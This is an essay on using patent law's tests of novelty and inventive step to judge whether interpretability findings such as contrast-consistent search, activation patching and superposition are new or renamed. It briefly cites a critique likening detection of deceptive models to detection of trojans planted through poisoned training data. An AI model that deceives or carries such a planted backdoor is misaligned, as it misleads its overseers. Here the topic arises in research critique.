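# Judging whether an interpretability finding is a discovery or an old idea renamed, with the tests of patent law

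## What interpretability findings claim, and how patent law tests novelty

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do, by examining their internal workings as well as their outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, which accounts for much of the field's recent growth, explains a network's behaviour by its parts and how they interact. Since 2020, researchers in this area have published many named findings and tools, and other researchers have objected, often in public, that several were old ideas under new names. Relabeling here means presenting under a new name something whose content and predictions people already knew.

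Patent offices and courts routinely handle a similar objection. They use one test to decide whether an invention is new and another to decide whether a new invention was obvious anyway. Whether these tests can help someone judge an interpretability paper depends first on what such a paper claims.

### A network doing arithmetic

Suppose a language model takes in the text "2 * (3 + 5) =" and answers "16". The model first splits the text into tokens, short pieces such as a digit or a bracket, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. The list that the network computes at one layer for one token is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer adds its own result to the list that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), write the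 step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, moves information between tokens. The MLP part transforms each token's list separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the list as it stands after attention. Because the layers only ever add, a researcher can split an activation back into the contributions of single components.

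To reach 16, the model may first compute 8, the sum in the brackets. Researchers may not find the 8 in a single neuron, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. They therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns spread over many entries of the list. If a toy activation has two entries, (3, 4), and a concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which measures how strongly the concept is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting such directions overlap. Barez and colleagues treat this as only a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

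A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions in a network that produce a behaviour, stated so that interventions can test it. One way to describe a mechanism is as a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them. The standard example of a circuit is the induction head. Given "ABABA", a model predicts "B" because some attention heads locate an earlier "A" while others attend to the token that came after it.

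Four tools come up again and again.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In the arithmetic example, a researcher would collect activations from many such problems and train the probe to predict the sum in the brackets. If the probe succeeds, the sum can be recovered from the activations, but the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It encodes an activation $x$ as a much longer list, $h = f(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E)$, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then reconstructs the activation as $x' = W_D h + b_D$. Each column of $W_D$ is a direction that may represent a concept. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who has worked on a rival family of methods, points out in the notes to a comic song about the field that even a perfect reconstruction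 would not identify one correct dictionary (Potts, *Methodological disaster zone*, 2026).

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run to see how the output changes. In an arithmetic example from Potts, a researcher runs the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", which gives 9, copies the activation hypothesized to hold the bracketed sum, and pastes it into the run on "2 * (3 + 5) =". If the hypothesis is right, the model now computes 2 × 3 and answers 6.

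A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to an activation to change a model's behaviour. Adding twice the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (3, 4) gives (4.2, 5.6) and raises the concept's strength from 5 to 7. In its best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified SAE features related to the Golden Gate Bridge until its model Claude mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

Interpretability papers can make four kinds of claim. A method claim offers a new tool, such as activation patching. A phenomenon claim reports an observed regularity, such as polysemanticity. A mechanism claim gives a causal account of how a network does something, as with induction heads. A framing claim offers a new way of describing what a network does, such as picturing a transformer's layers as sharing one communication channel. One paper may make all four, and an objection can refute one without affecting the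 others. Claims also differ in strength. According to Barez and colleagues, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing precisely which mechanism produces it.

### The charge of renaming

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, argued that the AI safety community working on interpretability had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He compared working out what a circuit does to program synthesis, the long-studied and difficult problem of generating a program from a description of its behaviour. He described contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a classifier on a model's activations for paired true and false statements, as a contrastive probe, and said its inventors had not engaged with the probing literature. He considered detecting a deceptive model nearly the same technical problem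 as detecting a trojan, a hidden misbehaviour that an attacker plants through poisoned training data. He also thought much of the work on superposition was less novel than it looked, given an earlier literature on "entanglement".

Some readers agreed warmly, while others thought the charge too strong. One accepted that circuit research might gain from program synthesis but denied that it was program synthesis renamed, since two problems can be similar without being the same. Another objected to equating deception with trojans, arguing that what counts as deception depends on standards for a model's reasoning and that deception need not show up as wildly different behaviour.

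Another group defended reframing itself, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they already know, so a new description can help them reach results more quickly than the old one would. Casper agreed that reframing can be productive but denied that these were examples of it. He said that the separate vocabularies had caused confusion and duplicated work in the field.

In the most useful reply, a reader asked for particulars. The reader wrote that groups work on the same idea under different names all the time, and that almost any paper looks less original to someone who searches the literature afterwards. A convincing charge would compare the new paper with a specific earlier one and show that the earlier one made the same points with much the same experiments. Casper had named earlier papers and dates, but he had mostly shown shared topics and missing citations, which do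 not establish that the work was the same. In the same discussion, somebody asked whether causal scrubbing, a way of testing hypotheses about circuits, duplicated older work on causal abstraction. One of the method's inventors answered that the team knew that work well, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The omission was a lapse in scholarship, but it did not settle whether the two methods were the same.

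### Two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the large overlap in work among people studying the same models to a historical accident. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about language. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018, and by 2020 their field's main conference had an interpretability track. These researchers used probes, attention maps, studies of single neurons and causal interventions.

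Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification and were then losing credibility. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the approach was new and important within computer vision. In 2021 the circuits researchers turned to language models, where a community with similar goals and methods already existed, but they mostly did not engage with it. Many newcomers came from outside NLP because they worried about catastrophic risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know they existed.

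When the two groups did meet, there was friction. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and Yonatan Belinkov complained that one prominent paper ignored about five years of relevant work. The word "mechanistic" had also become ambiguous by then. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings: research that finds causal mechanisms, any research on a model's internals, anything from the newer community, and interpretability research of every kind. The last two describe people or a field, so the label is poor evidence of what a paper contains.

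The history of activation patching shows how the separation affected who got credit. Potts traces the technique's use in neural networks to Vig and colleagues in 2020, and says Atticus Geiger independently rediscovered it and published just afterwards. Meng and colleagues called their version "causal tracing" in 2022, and the name "activation patching" seems to date from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that a popular guide to the field credits the 2022 paper. Potts co-authored Geiger's paper, so he has an interest in the matter, but he puts Vig's group first.

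Induction heads are a clear example from the same history of a finding that was new. Earlier researchers had described individual attention heads that behave predictably, and the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this as a step beyond what existed, and they come from the older NLP community, so they have little reason to flatter the newer one. Mechanistic interpretability is therefore not all relabeled NLP, even though activation patching is an older idea renamed.

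By November 2026, hardly anyone disputed this ancestry. In their survey, Barez and colleagues count work by Hinton in 1986 and Elman in 1991 as part of the history of mechanistic interpretability, although it predates the term by decades. They describe SAEs as building directly on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and they relate circuit discovery to efforts in the 1990s to extract finite state automata (simple rule-following machines) from recurrent networks. Saphra co-wrote the survey, so it does not confirm the 2024 history wholly independently, but some two dozen researchers from both traditions signed it. They say they draw these connections partly to separate new methods from adaptations of older ideas to new settings. Nearly every discovery builds on older ideas, so telling the two apart in a particular case requires a test.

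### What a patent examiner asks

A patent describes an invention and ends with a set of numbered claims. Each claim is a single sentence that lists the elements of the invention, and the claims determine what the owner may stop others from making or selling. A claim to a pencil, for example, might list (a) a wooden shaft, (b) a graphite core and (c) an eraser fixed to one end. An examiner compares the claim, element by element, with the prior art, which is everything made public before a given date. Under section 102(a) of the American patent statute, as quoted in Oppenheimer (2025), prior art includes earlier patents, printed publications, public use and sale, and anything "otherwise available to the public".

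Novelty is the narrower question of whether a single earlier document contains every element of the claim. If the examiner finds such a document, the claim is not new, as *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) explains in its outline of American practice. Lawyers call this anticipation. If an old catalogue shows a pencil with all three parts, the claim fails, even if the catalogue calls the eraser a "rubber".

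Suppose instead that one catalogue shows a plain pencil and another shows a loose eraser. Neither catalogue shows everything in the claim, so the claim is new. The examiner then asks whether joining the two would have been obvious to a hypothetical person of ordinary skill in the field. This second test is called inventive step, or non-obviousness in American law. The European Patent Convention also separates the two tests. Under the wording quoted in *New Method for Keyword Extraction for Patent Claims* (2024), an invention is new if it "does not form part of the state of the art", and it involves an inventive step if it is not obvious to a person skilled in the art.

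The second requirement, an inventive step, is separate from novelty, and legal systems have worked without it. According to a history by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, England's Statute of Monopolies of 1623 required novelty but no inventive step, and this remained so for more than two centuries. WIPO traces the modern requirement to a French law of 1791, under which merely changing a thing's form did not count as an invention. Oppenheimer calls it the harder requirement for applicants to meet today and the most common ground on which examiners reject claims.

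The leading American case on obviousness is *Graham v. John Deere*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1966. Klarquist's *Obviousness (Sec. 103)*, a law firm's digest of the case law, sets out the four factual inquiries on which the legal conclusion rests:

1. the scope and content of the prior art;
2. the level of ordinary skill in the field;
3. the differences between the claimed invention and the prior art;
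4. objective evidence of non-obviousness, or "secondary considerations", such as the failure of others, a long-felt need or commercial success.

The patent in Graham's own case covered a clamp that let the shank of a plow give way when it struck a rock. An earlier clamp held the shank above a hinge plate, and Graham moved it below. That difference made the invention new, but the Court held the patent invalid because a person of ordinary skill who wanted the shank to flex more would have seen at once to make the same change. Forty-one years later, in *KSR v. Teleflex*, the Court restated the law of obviousness in more flexible terms.

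Examiners at the European Patent Office generally use the problem-solution approach. They pick the closest piece of prior art, work out what technical problem the new features solve relative to it, and ask whether a skilled person who started there and faced that problem would have arrived at the claim. This approach considers much the same things as the *Graham* test, but it fixes a starting point and a problem before anyone judges obviousness.

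### Why borrow the tests

Separating novelty from inventive step is useful in interpretability because critics tend to confuse the two. "This is just probing" can mean that an earlier paper already contains everything in the new one, which is an objection to novelty. It can also mean that anyone who knew about probes would have taken the same step, which is an objection to inventive step and needs quite different evidence. For example, Casper pointed out that others had trained probes without labels before contrast-consistent search. If none of those earlier papers used paired true and false statements in the same way, the method was new in the patent sense, and the argument should have been about how large a step the pairing was.

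Patent examiners also have long experience with invented vocabulary, because applicants may define their own terms. An examiner who assumed that every new term described a new invention would approve many old ideas. To reject a claim for lack of novelty, an examiner must name an earlier document and show where it contains each element of the claim. Casper's critic demanded similar detail in 2023.

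There seems to be no established practice of judging scientific findings by patent doctrine, though some recent work comes close. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that splits a research proposal into claims and compares each with what they call prior art. They tested it on 380 disguised copies of 95 published papers. The mildest disguise changed only the voice, while the heaviest rebuilt the paper from a different theoretical starting point. The program rejected 367 of the copies and named the original for 366 of those. It also kept 91 of 100 novel proposals into which the researchers had spliced one old contribution, compared with 76 for the strongest existing check. These results are encouraging for claim-by-claim comparison, but each disguised copy came with a pool of at most 20 papers that always included the original. The test therefore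 measured how well the program recognizes an old idea among the papers it is given, not how well it searches for one. The program also has no counterpart to patent law's skilled practitioner.

Kashani (2026), in *QuantumNovelty*, goes further into patent law with a system that simulates panels of patent examiners for quantum-computing patents. A separate panel of simulated referees reviews scientific papers, so the system doesn't apply patent doctrine to them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends prior-art searches for discoveries made by AI, but doesn't use patent law's tests. It also lists forms that novelty can take, including a new mechanism, a new experimental method and the unification of separate domains. Ho and Ouellette, in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, instead brought scientific peer review into the patent office. In a randomized experiment,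 they recruited 336 scientific experts to comment on American patent applications.

Patent law exists to decide who gets a monopoly over an invention. A finding about a neural network is not an invention and gives no one a monopoly, so applying anticipation and inventive step to interpretability findings is an argument by analogy that has to be justified case by case.

The judge first restates the finding without its new vocabulary and notes whether it is a claim about a method, a phenomenon, a mechanism or a framing. This has to come before searching earlier work, so that the judge can look for the finding's content instead of its name. The judge then compares the finding with the search results in a claim chart, a table that pairs each element of the claim with the passage of an earlier source that may disclose it. If one source discloses every element, the finding is not new, and the judge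 does not need to ask whether it was obvious. If no single source does, the judge asks what a skilled practitioner would have done next, taking care not to treat the result as predictable just because it is now known. At this stage the judge also considers indirect evidence, such as surprise among experts, adoption by others or simultaneous discovery. For a claim about a mechanism, the judge must also ask whether the mechanism exists in the network and differs from the older account of the same behaviour, a question patent examiners seldom face.

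## Restating a finding without its new vocabulary

The first step is to rewrite the finding as a numbered list of elements, in words researchers used before the paper came out. Patent lawyers routinely split claims this way. When the shower makers Mira and Triton fought over a water heater patent, they agreed to divide its main claim into lettered parts, beginning with (a) an instantaneous water heater that has (b) a tank to heat the water flowing through it and (c) a diverter valve. Shakespeare Martineau, Triton's law firm, published the list in its account of the case. With such a list, the parties can disagree about one part, such as whether an older heater had the valve, while agreeing on what the invention is.

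### What a claim covers

Patent applicants may choose their own words, but examiners and courts look at what those words cover. In *Anan Kasei Co Ltd & Anor v Neo Chemicals And Oxides Ltd* (2019), the Court of Appeal considered a patent on ceric oxide, a catalyst that helps to clean car exhaust. The patent claimed an oxide "consisting essentially of a ceric oxide" with a surface area of at least 30 square metres per gram after five hours at 900°C. Lord Justice Floyd conceded that the quoted phrase might look like a tautology, but patent lawyers take it to mean that the product contains nothing else that materially changes its essential characteristics. He also identified two requirements that the claim doesn't state. The oxide must be solid, because otherwise nobody could measure its surface area, and it must have at least 30 square metres per gram before heating too, because heating never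 increases the area.

Research papers also have unstated elements. A paper might report that a probe "reads the model's beliefs". Restated, the claim has at least three parts: the activations contain certain information, a simple classifier can recover it, and the model itself uses it. A successful probe supports only the first two.

How far a restatement may depart from the original wording is partly a matter of judgment. English courts read a claim for its purpose and try to avoid what a judge quoted in Gowling WLG's *26th annual patent case law review* (2024) called "meticulous verbal analysis". Under the test for obviousness in the Court of Appeal's *Pozzoli v BDMO* (2007), a court looks for the claim's inventive concept and construes the words if it cannot readily find one. The European Patent Office (EPO) expects more of the applicant. According to Keltie's *Revised EPC Guidelines 2026*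 (2026), the EPO's draft guidelines require that a skilled reader can understand a claim's terms, as far as possible, from the claim alone, and an applicant whose claim is unclear has to amend it. Nobody can order a research team to amend a paper, so whoever judges it has to write the clear version, and the team should be able to accept it as a fair account of what they claimed.

### Different elements for different claims

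The elements to list depend on the kind of claim. For a method, they are the inputs, the operations and the output. For a phenomenon, they are the models and texts examined, the quantity measured and the regularity observed. For a mechanism, they are the parts, what each part passes on, the behaviour the parts produce together, and an intervention that should disrupt that behaviour. A framing is the hardest to restate because it may consist only of the new description. The judge can list what someone who accepts the framing would expect to observe. If there is nothing to list, the framing may still help people think, but it is not a finding about the network.

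The "causal tracing" method of Meng and colleagues was largely old. But they used it to argue that MLP layers in the middle of a language model play a large part in recalling facts, and that claim may be new, so it needs its own comparison with earlier work. A judge would likewise restate the Jacobian lens, a recent tool, separately from the description of a "global workspace" in Anthropic's model Claude.

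### Old products, new measurements

The closest parallel in patent law is a claim that defines a product by a parameter, which is a measured property such as density or melting point. An applicant can make up a new parameter, measure a familiar product with it, and claim everything whose value falls in a certain range. No earlier document mentions the parameter, so a search for it finds nothing, even if shops have sold the product for years.

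Lawyers named this habit "parametritis" in a 1990s English case about four Raychem patents. CMS's *Parametritis*, a law firm's digest, reports that the patents contained 110 claims. Raychem first said that 39 were independently valid, then reduced that to 16 by the end of the trial. Its opponents argued that it was patenting the prior art again by adding parameters that earlier documents had not mentioned, some measured on equipment that did not exist when those documents appeared. The court found every claim that Raychem relied on invalid.

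The court held that a patentee may, within wide limits, describe an invention in any terms, and that describing known ideas in complicated terminology is not a separate ground of invalidity. A court should judge the underlying technical contribution, and where the wording is long and obscure, it should work out what the claim really means. The court also considered the defence that nobody would have thought of limiting a claim by such a parameter. It said that might be true, but selecting products by an arbitrary measure with little technical significance involves no inventive step. Likewise, a new metric in an interpretability paper should get no credit merely for being unusual.

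EPO examiners now have written rules for these claims in *4.11 Parameters*, which separates two situations. In the first, the applicant's parameter replaces a recognized measure of the same property. If nobody can easily convert the new figure into the old one, examiners object that the claim is unclear because they cannot compare it with earlier products. Such a claim may also hide a lack of novelty. In the second, the applicant measures a property that nobody in the field had measured before. The EPO allows this if a skilled reader could carry out the test and compare the result with earlier products. Its example is a very fine sandpaper that works better when abrasive strips alternate with bare ones. The claim relies on an unusual parameter, the relationship between the widths of the two kinds of strip, but anyone can measure it and check whether an older sandpaper has it.

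British examiners can also search for the method of making a material instead of the unfamiliar parameters used to describe it. The Intellectual Property Office's *Examining patent applications relating to chemical inventions* (2017) advises that this may be enough when a claim gives both. An earlier document anticipates the claim if following its instructions would necessarily produce something within the claim, even if the document doesn't mention the parameters.

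### Who has to show a difference

Under the EPO's *Chapter VI*, on novelty, an examiner objects if the claimed product matches a known one in every respect except the parameter, and the applicant then has to prove that the parameter marks a real difference. Such a match is likely when both products are made from the same materials by the same process. In a decision on honeycomb structures, excerpted by the patent blog K's Law (2012), an EPO board found that an earlier document used the same starting materials and process conditions as the application, so it presumed that the products were the same. It required the applicants to show otherwise because they had chosen the unusual parameter and the office could not run comparative tests. In an earlier case summarized in XEPC's *CLR I C 5.2.3 Difference in parameters*, the applicants asked for the benefit of the doubt because the comparison was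 complex. The board refused because they had chosen to provide no evidence.

If tests show that a new product differs from an old one supposedly made by the same process, the EPO doubts whether the application describes every feature needed to make the new one. Similarly, when a renamed method gives different results from an old method with apparently identical steps, the paper may have left out the step that causes the difference.

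The burden also applies to inventive step. IPKat's *Burden of proof for inventive step based on an unusual parameter* (2022) describes a patent on shrink wrap for food. The wrap differed from earlier film only in having an infrared absorbance ratio of 1.65 or less, a measure the trade rarely used. The board found that obvious changes to the earlier film would give ratios in the same range. The patentee could not prove otherwise and lost. The board thought the patentee was trying to benefit from uncertainty it had created by choosing that parameter.

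There is a good case for dividing the work similarly in interpretability, because the people who introduce a measure are usually best able to say what it adds. But critics, unlike EPO examiners, can often run the comparison themselves on an open model. Once a critic has matched the new method's inputs and steps to those of an earlier one, whoever introduced the new term should have to produce a case where the two methods give different answers.

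Some new terms are too poorly defined to compare with older ones. In the ceric oxide case, Floyd recalled an earlier judge's example of a property measured in "Pinocchio units", which do not exist. He also discussed a claim to a protein with a higher apparent molecular weight than the natural version. The natural protein's weight varied with its source, and the patent did not specify which sample to use, so a skilled reader could only guess. Floyd distinguished this from a fuzzy boundary, which does not invalidate a claim. An interpretability paper has the same fault if it scores a direction against a "random baseline" without explaining how to draw the random directions, and nobody can tell whether its finding is new until someone supplies that definition.

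### An invented index

A made-up metric shows how much a restatement can remove. Cosine similarity, written *c*, measures how closely two directions point the same way. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Suppose a paper introduces an "alignment index" for pairs of directions inside a network:

$$A = e^{2c}$$

| Cosine similarity *c* | Alignment index *A* |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.05 |
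| 0.5 | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 |

The index *A* always rises with the cosine similarity *c*, and *c* can be recovered as ½ ln *A*, so both measures rank pairs in the same order. The index spreads the well-aligned pairs further apart, but a cutoff of 2.72 on the index accepts the same pairs as a cutoff of 0.5 on cosine similarity. If the paper uses the index only to rank pairs or apply a cutoff, the restated method is "compute the cosine similarity".

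Average similarity and average index can rank groups differently. If one group has two pairs with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, and both pairs in a second group have 0.55, the second group has the higher average similarity (0.55 against 0.5) but the first has the higher average index (3.64 against 3.00). If the paper's finding is a comparison of group averages, the restatement has to include the averaging, and the paper has to justify giving so much weight to the most similar pairs. That would be a small contribution, but it would be more than cosine similarity renamed.

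### The jangle fallacy

In 1927 Truman Kelley, an American specialist in educational measurement, called this kind of error the "jangle fallacy", the assumption that two things are different because they have different names. A well-known modern example from psychology is grit, defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. In a 2017 meta-analysis, *Much Ado About Grit*, Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms combined 88 samples covering nearly 67,000 people. After correcting for measurement error, they estimated a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness, one of the five standard personality traits.

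A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variance unshared, so grit is not an exact copy of conscientiousness in the way the alignment index is of cosine similarity. Credé and colleagues found that perseverance of effort, one component of grit, helped explain academic performance even after they accounted for conscientiousness. That component therefore seems to have added something, although most of grit was relabeling.

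Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata showed in 2025 that software can look for such duplicates. They used language models to turn questionnaire items, scales and construct names into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then used the embeddings to predict how measures relate in real data and to flag likely cases of one construct under two names. A similar tool for interpretability would work better if it compared descriptions of procedures rather than titles and abstracts, where new terms are most concentrated.

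### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Casper wanted to call contrastive probing, is harder to restate than an index. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations alone, without giving the method any correct answers to learn from. In older terms, the method has six elements:

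1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No".
2. Run both texts through a trained language model and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" group and the average "No" activation from the "No" group, so that the groups no longer differ merely in their last word.
4. Fit a linear classifier that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true.
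5. Use no truth labels. Choose the classifier so that the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1 and one of them is close to 0.
6. Answer a new question by averaging the probability for "Yes" with 1 minus the probability for "No".

To train the classifier, Burns and colleagues minimize a loss with two terms, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

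For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. A classifier that gives 0.5 to everything has perfect consistency, but the confidence term penalizes it by 0.25.

Most of the items on the list were already known in 2022. Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe. Casper cited a survey of learning from contrasting pairs, as well as the earlier probes without labels. Burns and colleagues cite other methods that use logical consistency without labels, but those start from a model's outputs. That leaves the training rule applied to activations, in which a probe learns from the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The phrase "contrastive probing" leaves out that rule. A restatement has to be as specific as the original, because almost any discovery looks old if described broadly enough.

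Casper had a better case against the word "unsupervised". He preferred "self-supervised" because somebody has to supply the paired statements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly points out that CCS still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

Burns and colleagues also reported a phenomenon: across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS reached 83.8%. However, they noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. Their framing, that CCS discovers "latent knowledge", drew on a problem that Paul Christiano and colleagues had already posed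 theoretically. Their closest claim to a mechanism was an explanation of why CCS works. They argued that truth has logical properties that few other features in a model share.

Later work has cast doubt on the explanation, and the original paper already gave a reason for doubt. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure, which took the difference between the two activations in each pair and classified the pairs along the direction in which those differences varied most. This reached 70.1% without the consistency loss, so that loss, the most original part of CCS, added about one percentage point.

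In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) then trained probes with each half of the loss separately. On five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy, the consistency term alone reached 60% to 70%, and the confidence term alone reached 81% to 100%. Burns and colleagues had added the confidence term to rule out probes that answer 0.5 to everything. When Schouten and Bloem ruled out that solution in other ways, the accuracy of the consistency term alone did not recover. They found that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Truth is often one of these, because the pairs are built to differ in truth.

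A classifier could also reach zero loss on CCS without tracking truth. It could instead track any yes-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by giving the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it does not. Whether a linear classifier can pick up such a property depends on the model's activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this objection to CCS, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise warns that the feature CCS finds need not be knowledge.

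CCS has a mixed record in practice. Schouten and Bloem found that its accuracy was close to chance on two of their nine datasets. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS scored 67%, 63% and 53% on three benchmarks, while a newer unsupervised method scored 77%, 91% and 68%. But CCS can be a new method even if it works for a different reason than its inventors gave, or less well than they hoped.

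Schouten and Bloem got further by restating the method. They argued that along a good direction, the two activations in a pair nearly cancel when added, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction. This turns CCS into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra with an exact solution. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the results no longer depended on the random numbers used to start training. In this case, removing the special vocabulary improved the method and clarified what was new about it.

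### When a new name helps

Old words can also hide a distinction that researchers need. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people in the field use "feature" both for a pattern inside a network and for the property of the input that the pattern represents. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and the property the content. Suppose a researcher wants to know which facts about a user a model represents, and whether single neurons or directions carry them. Someone with only the word "feature" could ask both questions, but might easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. Philosophers already had the separate terms, so a term can be new and useful to interpretability without being original.

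The term "latent knowledge" arguably helped in a similar way. If CCS had been called "contrastive probing", critics would mostly have asked about accuracy. The more ambitious name led them to ask whether the direction it finds represents knowledge at all, and they learned a good deal from trying to answer. To check whether a name helped in this way, a judge can write down the question it prompted and see whether anyone had already asked it in the older terms.

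## Searching for earlier work and comparing it point by point

Once the finding is restated as a list of elements, the person judging it can look for earlier sources that contain them. Patent law has rules about which sources count, how much each one must contain, and when an examiner may combine several. *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* (Yordy, 2021) describes the American rules.

### What counts as prior art

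Almost anything can be prior art, including a film scene or a passage from the Bible, if it became public before a cut-off date, normally the day the inventor filed the application. Obscurity rarely disqualifies a source. The federal appeals court for American patent cases accepted a doctoral thesis held in a single German library, because the library had indexed it. It later accepted an online article that no search engine had indexed, because the article appeared on a website well known in the field. For slides and posters, courts ask how long they were on display, how expert the audience was, and how easily a viewer could have copied them.

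The natural cut-off for earlier work is the day the research claim first appeared in public. A forum post from before that day counts even if few people read it, but a talk at an invitation-only workshop may not. Researchers also revise papers after posting them online, so each claim should have the date of the version that introduced it. A team that overlooked an obscure thesis may have done nothing wrong, but its finding was already public.

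### One source or several

To anticipate a claim, a source must contain every element of the claim, arranged in the same way. Yordy gives the example of a claim to a chair with a square seat, a back, and four legs at the corners of the seat. A book describing a chair with the same parts does not anticipate the claim if the legs are somewhere else. The source need not state an element that is necessarily present. For example, a container that is waterproof when capped must have a seal between the cap and the body.

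The source must also be enabling, which means that a skilled reader could make the invention from it without undue experimentation. It can omit details that such a reader could fill in. Examiners may presume that a source is enabling, and the applicant then has to show that it isn't.

The rules for obviousness are looser. An examiner can combine several sources and use whatever each one discloses, even if the device it describes doesn't work.

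The enabling requirement needs a substitute here, because a finding about a neural network is not something a reader can make. A reasonable one is that a competent reader of the earlier source could have derived the same prediction and tested it. Suppose someone remarks in a 2015 essay that networks may represent many concepts with few neurons. A later paper shows that this happens only when the concepts rarely occur together, and calculates how rarely. The essay anticipates the general idea, so the later paper's novelty can't rest on that. But the essay is compatible with any threshold, or with none, so it does not anticipate the calculation. It still matters for obviousness, since it may have given someone a reason to run the experiment.

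### What the superposition paper claimed

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state near the start that superposition "isn't a novel idea". Their contribution came from training very small networks on artificial data. Each input is a list of *n* numbers called features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild it:

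$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature, $b$ holds an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalizes errors in proportion to each feature's importance. The researchers created the features, so they could check exactly which ones the network had stored, but nobody has a list of a language model's features to check against.

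In the simplest case, two features have to fit into one number. The network can store one and drop the other, or it can store the difference $x_1 - x_2$. If only one feature is active, at 0.6, the difference is 0.6 for the first feature and −0.6 for the second, so the sign shows which one is active. If both are active, at 0.6 and 0.4, the difference is 0.2, and the network wrongly outputs 0.2 and 0. Storing the difference therefore causes errors only when both features are active.

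A short calculation shows when sharing pays. Leave out the constant $b$, let each feature be active with probability $p$, and give the first an importance of 1 and the second an importance $I$ of at most 1. The average losses are

$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac{Ip}{3}, \qquad L_{\text{share}} = \frac{(1+I)\,p^2}{6}$$

so sharing is better when $p < 2I/(1+I)$. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the threshold is about 0.18. Below it, the best network stores both features in the one number. Above it, the best network drops the second feature entirely. Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison and found abrupt switches in the networks they trained as well as in the theory. They call such a switch a phase change.

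In older or neutral terms, the paper makes seven claims that a judge can check separately:

1. One neuron can respond to several unrelated features.
2. A network can store more features than its activations have entries, by giving the features overlapping directions.
3. This works because few features are active at once.
4. Small networks trained on artificial features store them in this way.
5. A feature's rarity and importance determine whether the network drops it, gives it a dimension of its own or makes it share, with abrupt switches between these outcomes.
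6. Features that share settle into regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons.
7. A network can compute with features stored in this way. In the experiment, it calculated their absolute values.

### Four earlier bodies of work

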